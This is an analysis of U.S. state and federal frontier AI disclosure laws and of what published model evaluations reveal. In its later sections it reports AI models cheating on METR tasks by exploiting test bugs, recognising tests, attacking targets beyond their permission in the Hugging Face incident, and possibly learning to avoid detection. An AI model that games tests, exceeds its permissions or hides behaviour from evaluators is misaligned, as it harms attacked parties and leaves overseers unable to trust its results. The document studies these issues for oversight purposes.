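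A capability trigger would impose duties on developers based on what their models can do, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, however little computing the models used. Anthropic suggests in its framework that lawmakers may eventually need such a threshold, as the computing required for dangerous models falls.

A law that applies only to models with certain capabilities is hard to enforce because nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it. Either every developer must run expensive tests to find out whether the law applies, or developers can avoid the law by not testing. The results also depend on how well testers draw out a model's capabilities, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to test half-heartedly. Anthropic called its result on the CB-2 threshold uncertain even after extensive testing, so a court would struggle to decide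 whether a less careful company had crossed a similar threshold.

Under SB 53, California's reviewers should look for a definition that developers can tell before training will apply to them, that is simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but it is hard to verify because so few companies publish their training compute. Revenue is simple to apply and, for publicly traded companies, easy to verify. A capability trigger does badly on all three criteria, although it is the only one of these options that measures capabilities, which are the subject of the disclosure laws.

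The most promising designs use training compute to decide which models to evaluate further. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using the number of operations used in training as a first filter and leaving decisions about safeguards to later evaluations. The EU has a version of this design, which CSIS notes combines lower thresholds with a power to designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk. A U.S. version would need an office that could test models without their developers' agreement, but CAISI tests frontier models only by agreement.

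## What developers must publish under state law and the main federal bill

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report, and the three laws use nearly identical wording. Section 4 of the federal FRONTIER Act copies much of it.

### Three state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. That July, he turned it into a disclosure bill for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's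 SB 53*, called the law a blueprint for other states.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article of the law with a new one, so many reports from 2025 describe rules that will never apply. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists lower penalties among the agreed changes. MultiState found that much of the new text follows California's law, though it keeps several of New York's own provisions.

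Illinois's House passed SB 315 unanimously (Capitol News Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Before signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

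| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Transparency reports required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Office that administers the law | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
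| Who can sue for publication failures | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

For all of 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarize the assessments they made under their frameworks, but it won't require them to have frameworks. This should rarely matter, because California already requires companies of the same size to have one.

### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, implement it and comply with it. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly list the same ten subjects for a framework to cover. The U.S. House bill includes eight of them.

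| Subject | What the state laws require the framework to describe | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the developer uses national, international and industry standards | Similar |
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Similar |
| Mitigation | How it reduces the risks that its assessments find | No separate item |
| Release decisions | How it reviews assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | Similar, but for any internal use |
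| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Similar |
| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders | Similar, without naming insiders |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Similar |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff follow the framework | Similar |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including a model getting around oversight | No separate item |
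| Updates | When it revises the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report | Similar |

The federal bill's list has no item on how a developer mitigates the risks it finds. The omission may be an accident, since the bill refers twice to "such mitigation".

California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Under the California wording, a company that seldom hires outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so. A one-line answer is harder to defend under New York's wording, but neither version requires the company to hire assessors.

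Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could set just one for biological weapons, at the point where a model replaces a team of experts. The state laws allow several tiers but don't require them.

Companies must comply with these frameworks, whereas the earlier ones were voluntary. If a company's framework promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for biological risk, using only one breaks the law. A company is very unlikely to break a promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate". Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep frameworks vague, and among the state laws only New York's discourages this, by requiring detail.

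The FRONTIER Act has a stronger remedy. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, then review them at least once a year. Those requirements could make every developer set a threshold for cyber weapons or explain how hard it tries to elicit a model's abilities. They could also add the missing mitigation item. But the bill leaves the level of detail to the Under Secretary, whose rules could do little more than repeat the statutory list.

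New York's new office can make rules to implement the law, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's law gives no official a comparable power over what developers publish. In November 2026, California released recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

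#### Changing the framework

All four texts require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. Under the state laws, a developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The federal bill sets the same deadline for the justification. Only the federal bill defines a material modification, as a significant change, including one to how the company assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk.

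The 30 days start when the company changes its framework, so the published version can be out of date for up to a month. None of the laws requires advance notice or anyone's approval, and none sets a standard for the justification. A company could drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published the new text and its reasons by the deadline.

### The transparency report

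A developer must publish this report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes a release to a few vetted customers, but not giving outside evaluators access to the model. A developer need not publish a report on a model that never leaves the company, however capable it is. Large developers must instead send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

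The state laws don't define "substantial modification." They leave each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify, so two companies could make the same upgrade and only one would have to report it.

The FRONTIER Act does define the term as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. Read literally, the definition may not cover a model that the developer has trained further and released through the same interface, even if the training made it much better at hacking. The developer might have to report it as a new model instead. The Under Secretary would also write criteria for what counts as a significant change, which could settle this question.

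Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must include these items in its state-law report:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output that the model supports;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A customer would find most of this on an ordinary product page. A large frontier developer must also summarize:

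- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took under the framework for that model.

A developer can comply with the state laws by putting all of this in a system card, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. California and Illinois encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practices but don't require it.

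The FRONTIER Act has much the same list but would require every frontier developer to include the risk items in its report. This probably adds little for smaller companies, because the bill refers to assessments under a framework and only large developers must have one. The bill would also require information on "each" assessment and its results, while the state laws require summaries. That could make it harder to report a worrying result only as part of a general statement about a model's safety. But a later clause calls the same material "summaries", so the drafters may not have intended any difference.

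Illinois and the federal bill require the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". If developers used a common format, researchers could compare hundreds of reports by computer, though only on the test results that developers included. Neither text specifies a common format, but the Under Secretary could prescribe one by regulation.

The federal bill also allows a delay that the state laws do not. If a developer releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons, it can send its report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until it first deploys the model without those obligations. A company could give a powerful hacking model to defense contractors without announcing that the model exists. The government would still know about the model, which makes this a reasonable compromise for a short period,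 but the bill sets no time limit. California has a narrower exception, under which SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

### What the laws require about capabilities

All four texts use the word "capability" or "capabilities" in their rules on frameworks, where a developer explains its thresholds, but not in their lists of what a transparency report must contain. A developer therefore has to publish a capability finding only as part of its summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

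None of these publication rules requires a specific test, a minimum number of tests, or a standard for elicitation. A developer that tested its model for an afternoon would have to publish the same kinds of summary as one that tested for three months.

Suppose a large developer runs 60 tests on a new model: 25 on biology, 20 on hacking and 15 on the model's ability to do the company's own research. Its framework sets thresholds only for biology and hacking. The developer would have to summarize those two assessments, give the results, say how much outsiders were involved and describe any other steps it took. It could keep the 15 research tests private, even if they showed the largest jump in ability. It could report that the model stayed below both thresholds and that one outside firm had reviewed the biology work. The statutes don't specify how much detail a summary needs, though a court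 might find such a report too thin.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. In the state laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a model that writes exploits for a criminal gang directing each step. The federal definition is broader because it includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. This is an improvement, because much of the recent growth in dangerous capabilities has been in hacking. Developers can report more than the laws require, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

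Legislators in California and New York wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure was necessary. The laws they passed require disclosure but standardize only the list of subjects it must cover. Each company decides what to measure, how to measure it and what result would count as dangerous.

### Redactions

The state laws let a developer redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

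These laws do not expressly give officials the right to see the redacted passages. A state attorney general who suspected a company of hiding an embarrassing result would have to use general investigative powers or go to court. In Illinois, large developers must hire outside auditors starting in 2028, and those auditors will have access to unredacted versions.

The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. An official could then check whether a claimed trade secret was real. The bill would also let the Under Secretary set standards for justifying redactions.

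However, the bill gives developers more grounds for redaction. It lets them redact text to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms" and drops the requirement that a redaction be "necessary". Almost everything in a framework describes ways to prevent risk, so a company could stretch this ground to cover most of the document. The government would still have the full text, but the public might learn much less than under state law.

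A developer can also avoid the redaction rules by leaving a detail out. Suppose it writes that a model completed 7 of 10 steps in designing a virus, then blacks out the 7. It must explain the redaction and keep the number for five years, and under the federal bill the Under Secretary would receive the number. If the developer instead writes that the model "made some progress on design tasks", it has redacted nothing, so it does not have to explain anything, and the unredacted copy would not contain the number either. Leaving the number out will often be lawful, because the laws require only summaries.

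### False statements

Under the state laws, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

These bans also cover statements outside the required documents. A company would probably break the law if its chief executive told an interviewer that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon when the company's own tests showed that it could. False claims that a developer volunteers in a system card would probably be violations too. A careless error could also be a violation, because the exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere.

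The FRONTIER Act's ban would apply only to the transparency report, and only to a developer that *knowingly* makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It would not cover a false claim in the framework, or a result that the company got wrong through carelessness. It would not cover the interview either, though other laws against deceiving consumers or investors might. The ban is broader than the state bans in one respect, because it would cover a knowing falsehood on any subject in the report, such as a model's intended uses, even if the falsehood isn't material.

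The state version is better suited to capability disclosure because officials rely on what developers say about their models in blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators. A rule limited to one document lets a company be careless in those other statements.

Proving a violation could still be difficult. A developer might say that its model stayed below a threshold even though its testers had barely tried to bring out the relevant ability. If the company believed the result, a prosecutor would have to show that relying on such a weak test was unreasonable, and the statutes set no testing standard to compare it with. The publication rules also don't require a developer to keep the test records behind a summary, since the five-year retention duty covers only information that it redacted.

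### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, the penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, false statements and failure to follow the framework.

Only large frontier developers face these penalties. A smaller company that trained a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses don't apply to it if it breaks either rule. This is a serious gap in the ban on false statements, because telling the truth places little burden on a small company.

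The FRONTIER Act would let the U.S. Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation from any frontier developer, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate violation. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports under the bill could also sue. Both could ask a court to order the developer to comply, a remedy not included in the state laws' penalty clauses.

Suppose a large developer with a clean record publishes a new model's transparency report 30 days late. If each state treated this as one violation, the company would owe at most $1 million in each, or $3 million in total. Under the federal bill's daily count, the maximum would be $30 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the states' large-developer category, so a company might accept it to keep a damaging result quiet through a product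 launch. State prosecutors could try to raise the total by treating each missing summary as a separate violation, since the statutes don't say how to count violations.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The fine is $1,000 a day, compared with $10,000 a day under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts. The administering office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers.

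## How much a published report reveals about what a model can do

The state laws require large developers to summarize the results of their risk assessments, but not to explain how they ran the tests. Suppose a transparency report states that a new model scored 62.5% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Readers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would also need to know what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, how well people do on the same test, and what score would have worried the developer.

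### What readers need besides the score

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers) that test chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reviewers give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. They grade only how well the developer describes its tests, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test can earn full marks. No state law requires developers to use the checklist.

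Most of the criteria concern these seven kinds of detail:

| Detail | What the developer should explain | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model, how, and what ability they would need from it | Whether the test is relevant to a real danger |
| Test items | The number and format of the questions, with an example and a sample answer | How hard the test is |
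| Elicitation | The model version, prompts, tools and other techniques | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on during the test | Whether the model failed or refused |
| Human baseline | Who else took the test, under what conditions, and how they scored | Whether the score is high or low |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs and the margin of error | Whether a difference between two scores is real |
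| Decision rule | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the developer chose them in advance | Whether the result could have changed the developer's conclusion |

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a well-described threat, in which a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so a test of the model's troubleshooting is relevant. The same test would show much less about whether a model could help experienced virologists, who already have those skills.

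One example of a decision rule sets a threshold of 60%, the score of a human novice. Before testing, the developer decides that a score below that would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be weaker evidence that the model has the ability, and would call for further tests.

Uncertainty matters a great deal near such a threshold. Suppose the test has 48 questions and the model answers 30 correctly, which gives the score of 62.5%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is:

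standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error here is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 76%. With two more wrong answers, the model would have scored 58%, and the developer would have concluded that it lacked the ability. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 360 questions.

Some details of a weapons-related model evaluation are too dangerous to publish. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out such a detail and still earn the point if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The state laws' redaction rules have no such condition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could also state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, so that readers know whether it is a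 reason to doubt the result.

Reports would be easier to compare if developers described their benchmarks in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes standard fields for describing general benchmarks, including what each benchmark measures and which subjects it covers. A scheme like this could provide the common format that the Illinois law does not specify.

### What three detailed reports left out

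In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM checklist, which all three had worked on, to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed and before SB 53 took effect.

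Even so, the reports left out a lot. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None of the three included a sample question, a full description of how the company elicited the model's capabilities, or an explanation of what results would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, also lacked the last of these, so at least one gap persisted after SB 53.

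Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is imperfect, because the experts answered a harder version of one test than the model did, but it is much more worrying than the one in Google's report.

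OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a test's format can hide progress. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version was probably too easy to tell the two models apart. SecureBio made its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers about the limits of the format.

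Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. One partly redacted question would have settled that without giving away anything dangerous.

Some developers publish no results for a dangerous capability. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, noted that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber capabilities. CAISI's own tests, published with error bars, indicated that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in this area as Claude Opus 4.6 and probably ahead of every other open-weight model at its release.

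### How scoring and setup changed two results in 2026

METR's "50% time horizon" is a common measure of how well a model works on its own. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A horizon of 10 hours means the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person 10 hours, however long the model itself takes.

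When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

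| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, which left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

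The right scoring rule depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether the model can complete tasks as intended should count cheating as failure. An official worried about hacking should be interested in the cheating, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer system. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed METR's usual method, but readers would not have known that another scoring rule gave an estimate more than 20 times as long.

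METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That is a reasonable basis for a judgment, but the time-horizon results alone don't establish the conclusion. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

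The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score takes into account how many actions a model needs compared with people. The model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember from earlier turns.

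ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping old material.

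| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at the "none" effort setting with OpenAI's memory features than at maximum effort without them. The runs with these features also cost less. A report that gave only the Standard result, without the memory features, would have made Astra look much less capable than it is in OpenAI's own products.

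The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same help. In a report on dangerous capabilities, the model's better result matters more, since an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Developers face the same kind of choice between harnesses when they test a model's hacking skills, though ARC-AGI-3 itself doesn't test a dangerous capability.

Journalists soon mixed up the two sets of results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol.

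OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the same features affected the older model's score. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that a low score was misleading, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its point.

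ARC Prize notes that people can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because an individual may fail some games and waste actions in others. To compare the number of actions, ARC Prize used the median among people who finished each level. This is a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who gave up. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

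### When a model recognizes a test

A model can detect signs that a task is a test, such as an unrealistic company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files. If it then acts differently from how it would with a real user, the result is hard to interpret. It might hold back on a test of dangerous skills and so appear less capable than it is. On a test of conduct, it might follow rules that it would otherwise break.

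METR noticed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. It did not publish how often these occurred, so readers can't estimate how much they affected the results. None of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, although a developer could easily report how often the model mentioned being tested and whether its scores changed when testers excluded those runs.

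The limits of a published report matter most when a model appears to behave perfectly. OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test measured whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In its comparison, OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's safeguards were on. The comparison also can't show whether Astra would be as careful outside a test.

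METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A published report therefore can't settle whether a model has learned to avoid detection, however detailed its results are.

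### The record under SB 53

After California passed SB 53, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asked whether transparency reports would contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate". The evidence so far is limited. California keeps no public register of the companies the law covers, so there is no official list of which have complied.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for the law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards are substantive, but both companies published detailed cards before the law required any.

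No published review appears to have checked every covered company's documents against SB 53. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which independent reviewers graded companies' safety practices in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a more varied group of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. These grades suggest that the system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor guide to the rest of the industry, though a failing grade doesn't mean that a company broke SB 53.

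Basic questions about the law also remain open. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still listed how detailed a framework should be among the choices facing California. They concluded that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The new model had reached the "high" threshold, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range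 autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, so disclosure gave outsiders something to check. But OpenAI's ambiguous wording would make a violation harder to prove. A promise does little to constrain a release if the company can decide what the promise means in the same report that announces the release.

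No enforcement action brought expressly under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. But in September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

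Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests and that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The state wants a court to order monitoring systems, secure test environments, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

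Neither outlet mentions a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers illegal business practices in general, so the state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. But SB 53 sets no security standard for tests. Its maximum penalty of $1 million equals the penalties for 400 violations at the rate Bonta is seeking.

KQED reported that OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on the unreleased model, so the public first learned of its hacking ability from the attack.

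## Disclosure to the federal government by order and by agreement

No federal law required OpenAI to tell officials about the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order had required companies to report on their largest models during training. Since President Trump revoked it, federal officials have mostly learned about unreleased models by asking developers for access.

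### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing a powerful "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from tampering;
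- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had not tested in one of these areas had nothing to report on it. The section did not require companies to publish anything or to get approval before releasing a model.

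The order set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Department could update:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data center, with fast links between machines |

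The cluster threshold let officials identify companies that could train a reportable model. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold. At 40% of capacity, close to what Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1, it needs about 29 days. Such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips Meta used.

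In January 2024, the White House announced that it had begun compelling developers to report. Few models can have reached the training compute threshold for reporting at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used only a fifth of that amount, and xAI released Grok 3, which probably passed the threshold, only after Trump had revoked the order. The duty to report *planned* training was therefore the most useful part of the reporting requirement.

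### The proposed quarterly rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports routine. Its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

A company would have notified the bureau each quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. According to AGORA's summary of the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies that had reported before but had nothing new would have had to confirm that every quarter.

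The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, and that their reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, this was a very small burden for companies that could afford a training run of that size.

The more serious objections concerned who would have to report. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The same objection applies to the state laws that later adopted the 10^26 threshold. It is weaker against a confidential survey, because a company that reports a harmless model loses only some staff time.

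### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, describes it as giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. Presidents have mostly used it to make factories fill military orders first or to expand the supply of scarce goods.

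Section 705 of the Act also lets the president collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential.

Supporters of the order could cite that text and long practice. The Commerce Department already used section 705 to survey industries such as semiconductors, and the quarterly rule would have amended its regulations on industrial base surveys. The armed forces use AI, so officials have a defense reason to ask how much computing power American companies have and whether foreign spies could steal their models.

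Critics replied that the order was presented as a survey but regulated a commercial product. The quarterly reports would have continued indefinitely, whereas a study of an industry normally ends. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen is also more a question of public safety than of industrial production. If the Act covers such questions, it arguably lets a president demand safety data on any product that a terrorist might misuse.

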